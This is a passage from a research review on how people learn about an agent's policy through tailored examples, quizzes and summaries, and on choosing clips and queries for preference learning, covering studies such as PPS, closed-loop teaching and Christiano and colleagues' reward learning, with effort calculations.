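In an online study, Qian and colleagues described a policy to 33 people in words and checked whether PPS could identify the policy from their answers. For the navigation task, for instance, they wrote that the robot would go to the closest door but avoid door 4. Each participant then took three four-question quizzes per task.

| | Rescue | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
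| Candidate policies | 24 | 32 |
| Average correct answers out of 12 | 9.09 | 5.97 |
| People whose policy PPS identified exactly | 12 | 2 |
| People for whom it picked a near-identical policy | 7 | 12 |
| People for whom it picked another policy | 14 | 19 |

Random guessing would identify the exact policy for about one person in each task, so PPS did much better than chance in the rescue task but hardly better in navigation. The near-identical policies choose the same action as the described one in about 96% of states. Confusing them matters little to someone who wants a general idea of how the robot behaves, but more to someone checking for faults, who may be interested in the few states where the policies differ.

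The study can't show how many of the failures were mistakes by PPS. In the navigation task, participants' answers matched the policy they had just read about on only half of the questions. Some had probably misread or forgotten the description, or couldn't work out what it meant for the robot's next move. If a participant came to believe something other than the described policy and PPS detected that belief, the study counted it as an error. Qian and colleagues conclude that a description in words isn't enough to give people accurate beliefs about a robot.

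### Do personalised examples help?

The in-person trial involved 30 students at Rice University, 15 in each group. Everyone saw the same six examples of an old policy and answered 12 questions about it. The researchers then told them that a software update might have changed the robot. Participants saw three examples of the new policy, answered six more questions and saw three more examples. One group received examples that PPS had chosen using their answers, while for the other group the program chose examples for a general audience without using their answers. Neither group found out whether their answers were right.

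Afterwards, participants ranked the robot's priorities, removing false ones from the list and adding any that were missing.

| Average score on the robot's priorities | General examples | Personalised examples |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 70.77% | 86.15% |
| Rescue | 76.92% | 88.46% |

The personalised group also did better at predicting the robot's next action and at choosing their own action when working alongside it. Qian and colleagues call the improvement on priorities significant, but report no p-values or measures of spread. Differences of 12 to 15 percentage points are large enough to matter in practice, but with 15 people per group, these estimates could easily be inaccurate.

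Giving both groups quizzes was a good choice because it means the benefit can't come from practice in answering questions. But the trial had no group that skipped the quizzes and used the time to see more examples. The personalised group answered 18 questions so that the program could choose six examples, and a system without questions could have shown many more in that time. The trial therefore suggests that a system should use people's answers once it has them, but not that collecting them is worth the time.

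Participants didn't seem to mind the questions. They rated the importance of the questions at 5.27 out of 7, compared with 6.20 for the examples, and one called the quizzes "more of a sanity check". Given the choice, 16 of the 30 would spend three quarters of their time on examples and a quarter on questions, and eight would split it equally.

### What if the user's idea is not on the list?

PPS can't teach a policy that is missing from the list, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Choudhury and colleagues object to this restriction, and add that computation grows in proportion to the length of the list. But the program already needs the robot's policy to produce examples, so the designer can put it on the list. It is much harder to make sure that the list also contains whatever the user believes.

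Suppose a user thinks the rescue robot always does the nearest job first. None of the 24 candidates matches this idea, because each one is a fixed order. When the robot starts near the fire, the user's answers fit the real policy, and when it starts near the hospital, they fit an order that begins with the medicine, so the estimate will change from quiz to quiz. If most of the questions happen to start near the fire, the program will estimate that the user understands the robot, although they are wrong about what it does when it starts elsewhere. The program may still show a helpful example by luck, but it can't choose one to correct a mistake it can't represent.

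Longer lists of candidates help only up to a point. Four jobs have 24 possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, and even those leave out rules like "nearest first". Qian and colleagues suggest generating candidates by sampling from the robot's policy, writing them by hand or consulting experts. The last two methods depend on somebody anticipating how users will go wrong. Sampling produces variations on what the robot does, so it may miss misconceptions that are very different from it.

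The researchers think their results suggest that the assumption is not strong, though they accept that it may fail in practice. Their experiments were unlikely to show it failing, because the researchers had supplied the participants' beliefs. The online participants had read a description of a policy from the list, and the students had just learned the old policy. People who arrive with their own ideas about robots would be a harder test of the assumption.

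### Testing as part of teaching

The closed-loop teaching method of Lee and colleagues, also from 2024, needs no list of policies. It assumes that the user is trying to infer the agent's reward weights, and represents what the user might believe with a particle filter. This is a large set of guesses about the weights, called particles, each with its own probability. After each demonstration or wrong answer, guesses that fit it keep their probability, while the others lose more the further they are from fitting.

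The delivery robot that loses 3 points for mud and 1 point for each step illustrates this. For simplicity, suppose there are four guesses about how many steps mud is worth, and a guess's weight halves for each step by which it fails to fit the evidence. The user sees the robot take a two-step detour around mud, which implies that mud is worth at least two steps, then drive through mud to avoid a four-step detour, which implies that it is worth at most four. In a test, however, the user predicts that the robot will take a four-step detour around mud.

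| Mud is worth | At the start | After the detour | After the drive through mud | After the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 25% | 9% | 11% | 1% |
| 1 step | 25% | 18% | 22% | 6% |
| 3 steps (correct) | 25% | 36% | 44% | 46% |
| 5 steps | 25% | 36% | 22% | 46% |

Before the test, the program estimated that the user had probably learned the right value. The user's answer makes it just as likely that they overestimate the penalty for mud, so the next demonstration should again show the robot driving through it.

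When a few guesses have most of the probability, the program draws a new set concentrated around them, which can include values not in the original set. If an answer contradicts nearly all the guesses, the program resets the filter. It can therefore represent any combination of weights, but not a user who copies what the agent did in similar situations without thinking about its goals.

The teaching proceeds in lessons. A lesson on mud, for example, covers the lower and upper limits on its cost:

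1. The program shows demonstrations that each add one new piece of information.
2. It tests the user on a map that looks different from the demonstrations and contains distracting details.
3. If the user's route is wrong, it shows the right route next to theirs, followed by a simpler demonstration of the point they missed and another test.
4. If they fail again, it gives further tests with the right answers, but no more demonstrations, until they succeed. Then the next lesson begins.

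These tests are meant to teach as well as measure, unlike the quizzes in the PPS trial. The experiment with 206 people also addressed effort more directly, because each test replaced something the user could have watched.

Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, gives the average regret, or lost reward, for each task.

| Average regret | Demonstrations only | Tests with answers | Tailored teaching |
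|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Skateboard task | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In the delivery task, tailored teaching did no better than ordinary tests with answers. In the skateboard task, where the agent has to decide whether fetching a skateboard is worth the detour, tailored teaching cut regret by almost half compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.014). People's mistakes were smaller but not clearly less frequent, since the groups did not differ significantly when Lee counted only perfectly correct routes.

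In the skateboard task, the group that took tests without tailored help rated the teaching as less usable than the group that only watched (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5). Several people in the tested group asked for more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suspect that people find it frustrating to learn they have misunderstood something and then get no further instruction.

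### Do people hold the beliefs these systems model?

At the end of each task, Lee asked people to guess the agent's reward weights and checked only whether they had the signs right, meaning whether they knew what earned the agent a reward and what earned it a penalty. Even with tailored teaching, only 40 of 68 people got the signs right for the delivery robot, and 37 of 68 did for the skateboard task. Many people who had learned to predict the agent's behaviour reasonably well evidently couldn't identify the rewards and penalties behind it. Lee takes this as evidence that people don't do inverse reinforcement learning the way the program assumes, and suspects that some imitated what they had seen when the task got harder.

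Narayan reached a more favourable conclusion with the same two tasks. When 25 people had to explain their answers during the tests, 15 wrote mostly about costs and rewards, and only two referred mostly to earlier demonstrations. The two findings are compatible, because someone can reason about costs while having the wrong costs in mind. A model of goals may therefore describe how people think about the agent without accurately describing what they conclude.

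Lee compared three ways of helping people learn an agent's goals, in an analysis of 204 people. One group was told the goals directly, through a bar chart of the reward weights with exact numbers. Another received tailored teaching, and the third had both. The numbers stayed on screen during the final test, so nobody had to remember them.

| | Weights only | Tailored teaching only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
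| Average regret | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 5) | 4.21 | 3.65 | 4.19 |

People who saw only the reward weights made by far the worst predictions but felt they understood the agent better than those who had only tailored teaching. The weights completely determine the best route, but the user still has to work it out, and this group had no practice at that before the final test. Lee notes that an earlier experiment by Sanneman and Shah, comparing reward weights with HIGHLIGHTS clips, found the opposite. The advantage of examples over numbers may therefore depend on the task and on how well the system chooses the examples.

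A system could also learn from earlier users' answers instead of each new user's. Narayan collected the wrong routes drawn by participants in Lee and colleagues' study and picked out the most common misconception for each test. One was that crossing mud carried a smaller penalty than taking two steps. New participants then saw wrong routes based on these misconceptions, explained what was wrong with them and corrected them. Everyone followed the same series of demonstrations and tests, so the program did not need to model each person. Records like these could also help a designer write a better list of candidates for PPS.

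The experiment compared this with ordinary tests and with tests in which people explained their own answers. Among 39 participants, the type of test had no significant effect on the number of correct routes (p = 0.53) or on regret (p = 0.70). Thirty people returned a day or so later for another test. Those who had written explanations had improved slightly and the others had got slightly worse, but this difference was also not significant. Narayan sees the difference as a sign that explaining helps people remember a policy. Similar results in schools make that plausible, but the groups that returned had only 8 to 12 people each.

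Narayan also noticed in pilot tests that people often found a test more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A system that chose examples by asking users which ones had helped would therefore tend to show them more examples that confirmed their beliefs.

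## How are clips chosen when the user's feedback also trains the agent?

PPS and closed-loop teaching use people's answers to correct what those people believe about an unchanging agent, whereas preference learning uses the answers to change the agent. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, a program fits a reward model to many such choices, and the agent trains to maximise the modelled reward. This method suits goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down or demonstrate, such as a good backflip.

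*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this approach up to agents with deep neural networks. The approach has since become central to training language models, where people compare two written answers instead of two clips. Collecting comparisons is still slow and expensive, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to choose them better.

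### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a score. If the scores add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, the chance is 73%. Chess ratings are similar in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Christiano and colleagues also assume that 10% of answers are random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is clear. This lowers the prediction to 71%. The program adjusts the scores until its predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. People can also call a tie, which the program counts as an even split between the two clips, or say they can't tell, in which case it discards the pair.

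The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare a pair. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Each task or game took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward, but the Atari results were more mixed. Teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which there was no ready-made reward, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

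If clips are very short, people spend most of their time working out what is going on. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per second of video. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. *LEMUR* (2026) tested clips of one, 35 and 50 steps, with 300 comparisons per teacher. Longer clips gave better results, perhaps because they provided more context, but the method still worked with shorter ones.

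The clips also have to show the agent's current behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

An agent produces far more pairs of clips than anyone could compare. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons so far. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and showed the pairs on which the predictions varied most. (The disagreement clips in an earlier section come from two agents that would act differently, whereas here the models disagree about what the user wants.)

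In this invented example, a person is teaching a robot to walk:

| Pair of clips | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A steady walk and a fall | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Two nearly identical walks | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A fast stumble and a slow, steady walk | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.11 |

Each percentage is a model's predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip. The program shows the person the pair with the stumble because their answer will show which model is right. It skips the nearly identical walks because all three models predict that the person could choose either.

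Christiano and colleagues called choosing pairs by disagreement "a crude approximation", and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Later results are also mixed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared the two approaches on 12 tasks, using simulated preferences. With one learning method, PreferenceEKF, choosing by disagreement looked worse overall than choosing at random because it did so badly on two tasks, one involving a pen and the other a large maze.

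A pair of clips that should be informative in theory may be too hard for a person to compare. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes an earlier selection method that could pick two options a person found equally good or equally bad. The paper's alternative weighs how much the program would learn from a correct answer against how confidently the person could give one.

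People may also base their choice on only part of what they see. Someone who prefers the faster of two routes may not have noticed that it passed close to a vase. For each question, *Asking Smarter Questions* therefore assumes that the person will pay attention only to certain features, and ignores the others when interpreting the answer.

At the other extreme, some comparisons are so easy that the program learns very little from the answer. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid these in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* by leaving out any policy that is worse than another in every respect. Their system needed fewer queries in two test environments, again with simulated preferences.

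### What people learn about the agent from these clips

Someone who answers 700 comparisons watches about 35 minutes of video, but the video isn't a good summary of the finished agent. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed the untrained agent, and many others showed it partway through training. Selecting clips by the reward models' disagreement also leaves out behaviour the models agree about, even if the agent does it constantly.

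The pairs can also be misleading. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, imagine a robot arm that puts away dishes. It has learned from earlier answers that it should stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. The most informative pair shows a low route that ends with the dishes stacked and a high route that doesn't. A person who sees this pair will probably think the robot still doesn't know it should stack the dishes.

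Habibian and colleagues assume that viewers expect a robot's questions to match what it has learned. If a feature varies within a pair, the viewer thinks the robot is unsure about it. Their model compares the mean and standard deviation of each feature in the pair with the robot's own estimates. The probability of a question is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the two sets of numbers.

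Suppose height and stacking distance both run from 0 to 1. The robot's estimate of the right stacking distance is 0 with no spread, while its estimate of the right height is 0.5 with a spread of 0.3.

| | Stacking distance (mean, spread) | Height (mean, spread) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot has learned | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 | – |
| Stacked at height 0, unstacked at height 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.54 |
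| Stacked at height 0.2, stacked at height 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0 |

Both pairs ask about height, but only the pair with two stacked routes matches what the robot has learned. To find such pairs, the program maximises

information the robot gains + λ × viewer's belief in what the robot has really learned

where λ sets how much weight to give the viewer. As the answers accumulate, the robot has less left to learn, so the questions increasingly show what it has learned. The later questions therefore come to resemble a behaviour summary.

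In simulations, viewers learned no more about the robot from questions chosen only to teach the robot than from random questions. The robot also learned no more than it did from random questions when the questions were chosen only to inform viewers. The combined method worked well for both the robot and the viewers, but the simulated viewers reasoned exactly as the model assumes.

Habibian and colleagues also ran two small in-person studies. In one, ten people answered eight questions for each task. They thought the robot learned their preferences about equally well with either method, but found the combined questions easier and more revealing. In the other, the researchers secretly stopped the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 purely informative questions, the ten participants were unsure whether the robot had learned any of their three preferences, including the two it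 had learned. With the combined questions, they correctly recognised that it had learned those two but not the cup. So helping the person understand the robot need not slow its training, at least in tasks with two or three features.

### Getting more from people's effort

Comparing one pair at a time is slow, and users can't choose what to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lets people judge whole groups of clips. The program arranges the clips by similarity in a ring-shaped chart. The user clicks on part of the ring to select a group, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which of two groups is closer to the goal. Lines across the chart mark past comparisons and suggested new ones.

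If someone prefers a group of eight clips to a group of five, this could count as 40 preferences, one for each pair of clips across the two groups. Training on all of them often left the agent stuck with mediocre behaviour, so the program uses only as many pairs as the larger group has clips, in this case eight. It suggests groups of similar size for which the reward models' predictions differ on pairs across the two groups but agree on pairs within each group.

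In simulations of six tasks, users who explored the chart trained agents that scored 69% higher on average than agents trained with single pairs. But these users also supplied more preferences, an average of 690 compared with 400. When Kompatscher and colleagues equalised the number of preferences, the advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078), and agents trained with groups chosen by the system scored lower than those trained with single pairs. The benefit seems to come from users giving preferences faster and choosing what to compare. The simulation probably overstates the value of that choice, because the simulated users knew the true average reward of each group.

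Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning then used each interface for 21 minutes to train a hopping robot. They supplied 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs. According to the true reward, 10.8% of the preferences given with groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% with pairs. Robots trained with groups scored about 61% higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the group interface harder to use and more mentally demanding, but all ten commented favourably on the information it gave them. The chart may therefore help people understand the agent better than single pairs do, though the study didn't test this.

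Another way to save effort is to request help only when the agent needs it. SPARQ, a method from Muraleedharan and J H's *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), requests help when the agent's performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It then waits before it can make another request. In the test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube, and a simulated helper chose the arm's next action after each request.

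| When the system asks | Success rate | Requests per success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 0.66 |

SPARQ halved the number of requests compared with asking at every step, but asking at random did just as well. Muraleedharan and J H say this is because the task is so simple that help is useful at almost any moment. They expect SPARQ to do better in harder tasks but haven't tested it in one.

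A system can also share the work among several people, if it can estimate how reliable each person is. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), trainers say whether single actions are right or wrong, and the program estimates the probability C that each trainer's answer is correct. If a trainer approves an action, the odds that it is the best one are multiplied by C / (1 − C). This multiplier is 9 for a trainer who is right 90% of the time, but 0.43 for one who is right only 30% of the time, whose approval therefore counts against the action.

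After each run, the program requests feedback on the actions where it is least certain whether they were the best choice. Erskine and colleagues tested this with four simulated trainers, whose reliability ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent had to keep a patient's blood glucose within a healthy range. The table shows the percentage of time that glucose was within this range during training.

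| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Having any feedback at all produced most of the improvement, and choosing which questions to ask added another 5 to 8 percentage points. Choosing the questions made little or no difference in a taxi game and on open maps of a frozen lake. It helped more on maps where every route must pass through particular gaps. Erskine and colleagues suggest that on an open map the program may be uncertain only because several moves are equally good, so the user's answer hardly matters.

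### Can users tell whether their feedback helped?

People may assume that an agent improves whenever they correct it. Solomon and colleagues tested this with the grid world of lava and coloured balls described in the first section. They told participants that updates could make the agent worse. After each of five rounds of corrections, Solomon and colleagues presented the update in one of four ways, with the 280 participants divided into groups:

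- **Notice only**: a message that the agent had changed, with no clips and no option to reject the update.
- **Same board**: the old and new policies side by side on the board where the person had just given feedback.
- **Random board**: both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- **High-contrast board**: both policies on the board where their scores differed most.

Updates often made the agent worse. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the feedback board, but only 65% improved its average score over all 18 boards.

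People who saw the high-contrast board were significantly better than every other group at choosing the policy with the higher average score. People who saw the same board again were better at judging the update's effect on that board, though not significantly better than the notice-only group, where the system always adopted the update. When an update helped, the same-board group chose correctly for the feedback board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the high-contrast group.

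The largest difference appeared when an update made the agent worse. People who saw the high-contrast board then chose the better policy overall 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the same board, which is below the 50% expected by chance. The same-board group had seen the agent do what they had just taught it, but had not seen how it had got worse elsewhere.

By the end, the high-contrast group also had the best agents, averaging a score of 9.77, against 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the notice-only group. Participants then chose whether to play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play. The high-contrast group chose the agent most often, but the difference was significant only against the random-board group. It was also the only group in which people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. This is some evidence of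 appropriate trust, which means relying on an agent where it performs well and not where it fails.

Despite these differences, the three groups that saw clips were about equally satisfied, and people who saw the same board gave the highest ratings for how well the clips showed the effect of their feedback. A designer who relied on these ratings might choose the display that led people to accept harmful updates.

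The main obstacle to using this method in practice is that the system picked the high-contrast board using the true score. When people are training an agent because nobody can write down the reward, no such score exists. A learned reward model could replace it, but any mistakes in the model would then affect both the agent's training and the choice of clips people use to check the agent. Amitai and Amir's disagreement method doesn't need a known score because it uses the agents' own Q-values, but these can also be wrong.

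Even with the true score, the board with the biggest difference can give the wrong impression of an update. Suppose an update gains half a point on each of 17 boards and loses 6 points on an 18th. It gains 2.5 points in total, but the high-contrast board shows only the loss. That board would still suit someone who cares most about rare failures. The study switched between ready-made policies instead of retraining one, so its rates of helpful and harmful updates may not apply to other systems.

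### Showing a summary between rounds of teaching

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) makes a summary part of training. Users taught a car to drive in a racing game by demonstrating with a controller and giving instructions such as "slow down before turns". A language model turns the instructions into a readable program for the policy and describes it in English. The demonstrations then set the numbers in the program. The user reads the description, watches test runs from any starting position, and decides what to teach next.

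The study had 34 participants, most with little or no experience of developing AI. Half used InterPReT, and the other half trained an ordinary neural network using only demonstrations. Both groups could watch test runs. On the training track, the two groups' cars drove about equally well. The InterPReT group used 5,455 demonstrations on average and the other group 9,699. These figures must count recorded moments rather than separate drives, which would make them roughly four and six and a half minutes of driving. InterPReT didn't save participants time overall. Its sessions averaged 36 minutes and the other group's 28, though the difference was not significant.

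InterPReT cars were faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and when the researchers added random errors to the controls. They also improved with each round of teaching. Some participants borrowed terms from the summary. After reading that the car slowed down when a value called "border" was high, one person told the car to accelerate when "border" was below 0.4.

This suggests that a summary can help people give more precise instructions, but the study can't show how much the summary contributed. Only the InterPReT group saw summaries, and they also gave instructions and trained a different kind of policy. The summary also may not exactly match how the car drives, because the language model writes it before the demonstrations set the final numbers.

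Users did not recognise that the InterPReT cars drove better on new tracks, one of the method's main benefits. The InterPReT group rated their car's driving on the training track more highly than the other group did, but the two groups had similar expectations for new tracks. Users had done all their test runs on the training track, so, as in the grid world, they had little basis for judging how the agent would behave elsewhere.

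## How much human feedback is enough?

Summaries require three kinds of work from people. Viewers watch clips, users answer questions or write queries, and experts prepare material in advance, such as the predicates for ASQ-IT or the candidate policies for PPS. A method that reduces one kind often increases another, so counting clips or questions doesn't show which method takes the least effort.

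### Three costs

The table shows how much work went into explaining one agent in the main studies. Researchers chose or observed these amounts, and smaller amounts might have worked just as well.

| Method | Study | Watching | Answers or queries | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | Amir and Amir | 5 clips | None | Settings such as clip length |
| HIGHLIGHTS with bar charts | Septon and colleagues | 5 or 8 situations | None | A reward that splits into meaningful parts |
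| Interestingness elements | Sequeira and Gervasio | Usually 4 clips | None | A choice of which kinds of moment to show |
| Written summary | Admoni and colleagues | 2 minutes of video, then a text | None | A language model to write the text |
| ASQ-IT | Amitai and colleagues | 30 clips | 6.4 queries | Predicates and menus |
| AI Teacher | Qian and Unhelkar | 25 single actions | Users can request up to 25 of these, and also take quizzes | 24 to 32 candidate policies |
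| PPS | Qian and colleagues | 12 examples, half of them from an older version | 18 answers | 24 or 32 candidate policies |
| Closed-loop teaching | Lee and colleagues | 11 or 22 demonstrations and tests in total | Part of the same total | A list of what the agent's reward depends on |

The units differ a lot. An AI Teacher example shows one action, while a HIGHLIGHTS clip from the Pac-Man experiments shows 40 states, so 25 examples are much less to watch than five clips. The ASQ-IT figures cover only the search for the second agent's trigger. In the same task, people with HIGHLIGHTS wrote no queries but watched 47 clips on average. Their player held only 40 clips, so some people must have rewatched clips.

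Training an agent usually takes far more feedback than understanding one. Participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) rated 159 clips for one simulated robot and 115 for another. Christiano and colleagues used at least 700 comparisons per task.

Preparation counts for less when more people benefit from it. If experts spend P hours preparing a system, and each of n users spends W hours watching and A hours answering or asking, the total is

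P + n(W + A)

If an expert needs 40 hours to write and test a set of predicates, and the resulting menus save each user half an hour, it takes 80 users to recover the expert's time. An engineer checking a single agent alone might do better to watch 47 clips.

Designers can also choose who prepares the list of candidate policies, and Qian and Unhelkar describe three ways to do it. Designers can survey users about what they expect the robot to do, but then have to translate the replies into mathematics. Users can steer the robot to show what they expect, but turning these demonstrations into policies may take too much data to be practical. Or a program can shuffle the weights in the robot's reward and compute the best policy for each arrangement. Qian and Unhelkar chose the last method, which uses computing time instead of people's time but can produce only policies for goals that resemble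 the robot's real ones.

### The smallest number of answers

A quiz question with five possible actions has five possible answers, so n questions have 5ⁿ possible sets of answers. To single out one of N candidate policies, each candidate needs its own set of answers:

5ⁿ ≥ N

Two questions allow 25 sets of answers, just enough for the 24 candidates in the rescue task. The 32 candidates in the navigation task need a third question, which allows 125 sets.

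These minimums assume that every question splits the candidates evenly over all five actions, which can't happen in these tasks. The rescue candidates differ only in the order of four jobs, so a question can reveal at most which available job the robot would do first. Each question therefore has at most four possible results, and two questions can separate at most 16 candidates. Three questions are enough if they show which job comes first, then which of the other three comes next, and then the order of the last two.

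The navigation task needs more feedback. Each candidate is a set of doors, and the robot heads for the nearest door in its set. If no answer shows the robot heading for door 5, the answers fit equally well whether or not door 5 is in the set. The program therefore needs at least one answer for each door the robot uses. One description in the online study had the robot going to the closest door but avoiding door 4. That leaves four doors, so the program needs at least four answers, or at least five if the robot uses all five doors.

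PPS collected 12 answers in each task, well above these minimums, yet it identified the exact policy for only 12 of 33 people in the rescue task and two of 33 in navigation. Much of the gap probably comes from noise. People's answers matched the described policy 76% of the time in the rescue task and 50% of the time in navigation. If a person answers as the policy would with probability q, and otherwise picks evenly among the other four actions, each answer carries at most

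log₂ 5 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ ((1 − q)/4) bits

A perfectly reliable answer carries 2.32 bits of information. An answer that is correct 76% of the time carries about 1.04 bits, and one that is correct 50% of the time carries about 0.32. Identifying one of 24 candidates takes 4.58 bits, and identifying one of 32 takes 5 bits.

| | Rescue | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate policies | 24 | 32 |
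| Fewest answers if every question splits the candidates five ways | 2 | 3 |
| Fewest answers given how the candidates differ | 3 | Up to 5 |
| Fewest answers at people's actual reliability, with ideal questions | 5 | 16 |
| Answers that PPS collected | 12 | 12 |

So 12 answers were probably too few to identify the policy reliably in the navigation task, however well the program chose its questions. The calculation oversimplifies by treating every mismatch as a random slip. Someone who misread the description but answered consistently would give more information than the table indicates, though about the wrong policy.

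Other mismatches come from how the questions work. When the rescue robot has to go up and to the right, it always goes right first. Someone who knows where the robot is heading but not this rule may still choose the wrong action. Qian and colleagues suggest that some participants needed more detailed guidance of this kind, and that others may not have paid attention because they took part online. More questions can average out occasional slips but not random clicking, which a longer quiz may make more common.

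Near-identical policies explain another part of the gap. In navigation, the described policy and its closest rival choose the same action in 96.47% of the 400 states, so they differ in only about 14. Twelve questions about random states would have only a 35% chance of including any of them. A program can search for such a state, but then the choice between the two policies may depend on a single answer, and answers in this task were right only half the time.

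### How long a person must watch to see a rare fault

Someone who wants to find faults without asking anything can watch random episodes, meaning complete runs of the agent. The chance of missing a fault that occurs in a fraction p of episodes is again (1 − p)ⁿ after n of them. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If a fault occurs in 1% of episodes, a reviewer needs to watch 299 randomly chosen episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that occurs in a fraction p of episodes, the number is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, this is roughly 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

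| Episodes with the fault | Episodes to watch | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Half an hour |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |

These figures hold only if the viewer recognises the fault whenever it appears. A viewer who notices it only half the time needs 598 episodes instead of 299. The episodes also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the agent, because driving in dry weather won't reveal a fault that occurs only on wet roads. Even after 299 faultless episodes, the fault may still exist, although a fault as common as 1% would probably have appeared.

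With a selection method, a computer can do most of this watching instead of the person. HIGHLIGHTS chose its five Pac-Man clips from 50 simulated games. A fault that affects 1% of games has a 39% chance of occurring at least once in 50 games. Searching 299 games would raise that chance to 95%, and the person would still watch only five clips.

This saving depends on how highly the method ranks the fault. If the fault is sure to be among the top five clips whenever it occurs, five clips can replace 299 episodes. If it makes the top five only one time in ten, the viewer's chance of seeing it falls to about 10%, compared with 5% from watching five random games in full. An agent that rates lava as only slightly harmful will give its walk through the lava a low importance score, so selection may save the least time on faults that the agent itself doesn't detect.

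Watching clips further down the list doesn't necessarily help. HIGHLIGHTS users in the ASQ-IT fault study complained that the clips tended to show the moments around a crash but not always what led to it. One of them watched 108 clips and gave only a partly correct final answer, while the one person who got it exactly right watched 30.

A good query makes the fault more common among the clips the person sees. In that study, a clip that began with the trigger could show the agent's change of behaviour straight away. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users recognised the first agent's trigger as soon as they asked for it. If a fault followed its trigger only half the time, five matching clips would give a 97% chance of seeing the fault, even if the trigger came up once in 1,000 episodes. But the user still has to think of the right trigger, and the library has to contain it.

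### Better questions

Well-chosen questions save the most effort when there are many candidates. Asking about 32 candidates one at a time could take 31 questions, while questions that halve the list each time take five.

Asking a different kind of question might save more feedback. At the end of the PPS trial, Qian and colleagues asked people to put the robot's jobs in order. In the rescue task, one such answer could identify any of the 24 candidates, and people could give it without knowing whether the robot goes right before it goes up. But someone who knows the order may still be unable to predict the robot's next move. A sensible compromise might be to ask for the order once and then check it with a few predictions, though neither PPS nor the AI Teacher has been tested this way.

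Shortening the clips can increase the total time people spend giving feedback. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* used clips of up to 200 steps because people could not properly judge behaviour from 50. A shorter clip saves the viewer a few seconds, but if the rating is unreliable, the program may need several more ratings to make up for it.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a program that answers questions or learns from examples in place of a person. The designer decides what it believes, and can therefore check whether a system estimates those beliefs correctly. A simulated user can also answer more questions than most people would be willing to. In the tests of PPS, each one answered 200.

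Simulated users can help to set the size of a summary. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* describes tests of summaries with 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 states, with 75 runs for each combination of settings. The researchers looked for the smallest size beyond which the same versions of their methods kept performing best, which was 24 states for the HIV task and 12 for Pac-Man. In the grid world, simulated viewers who imitated the agent did better with every increase, so the researchers chose 24 based only on viewers who inferred its goals. The chosen size therefore depended partly on which kind of viewer they simulated.

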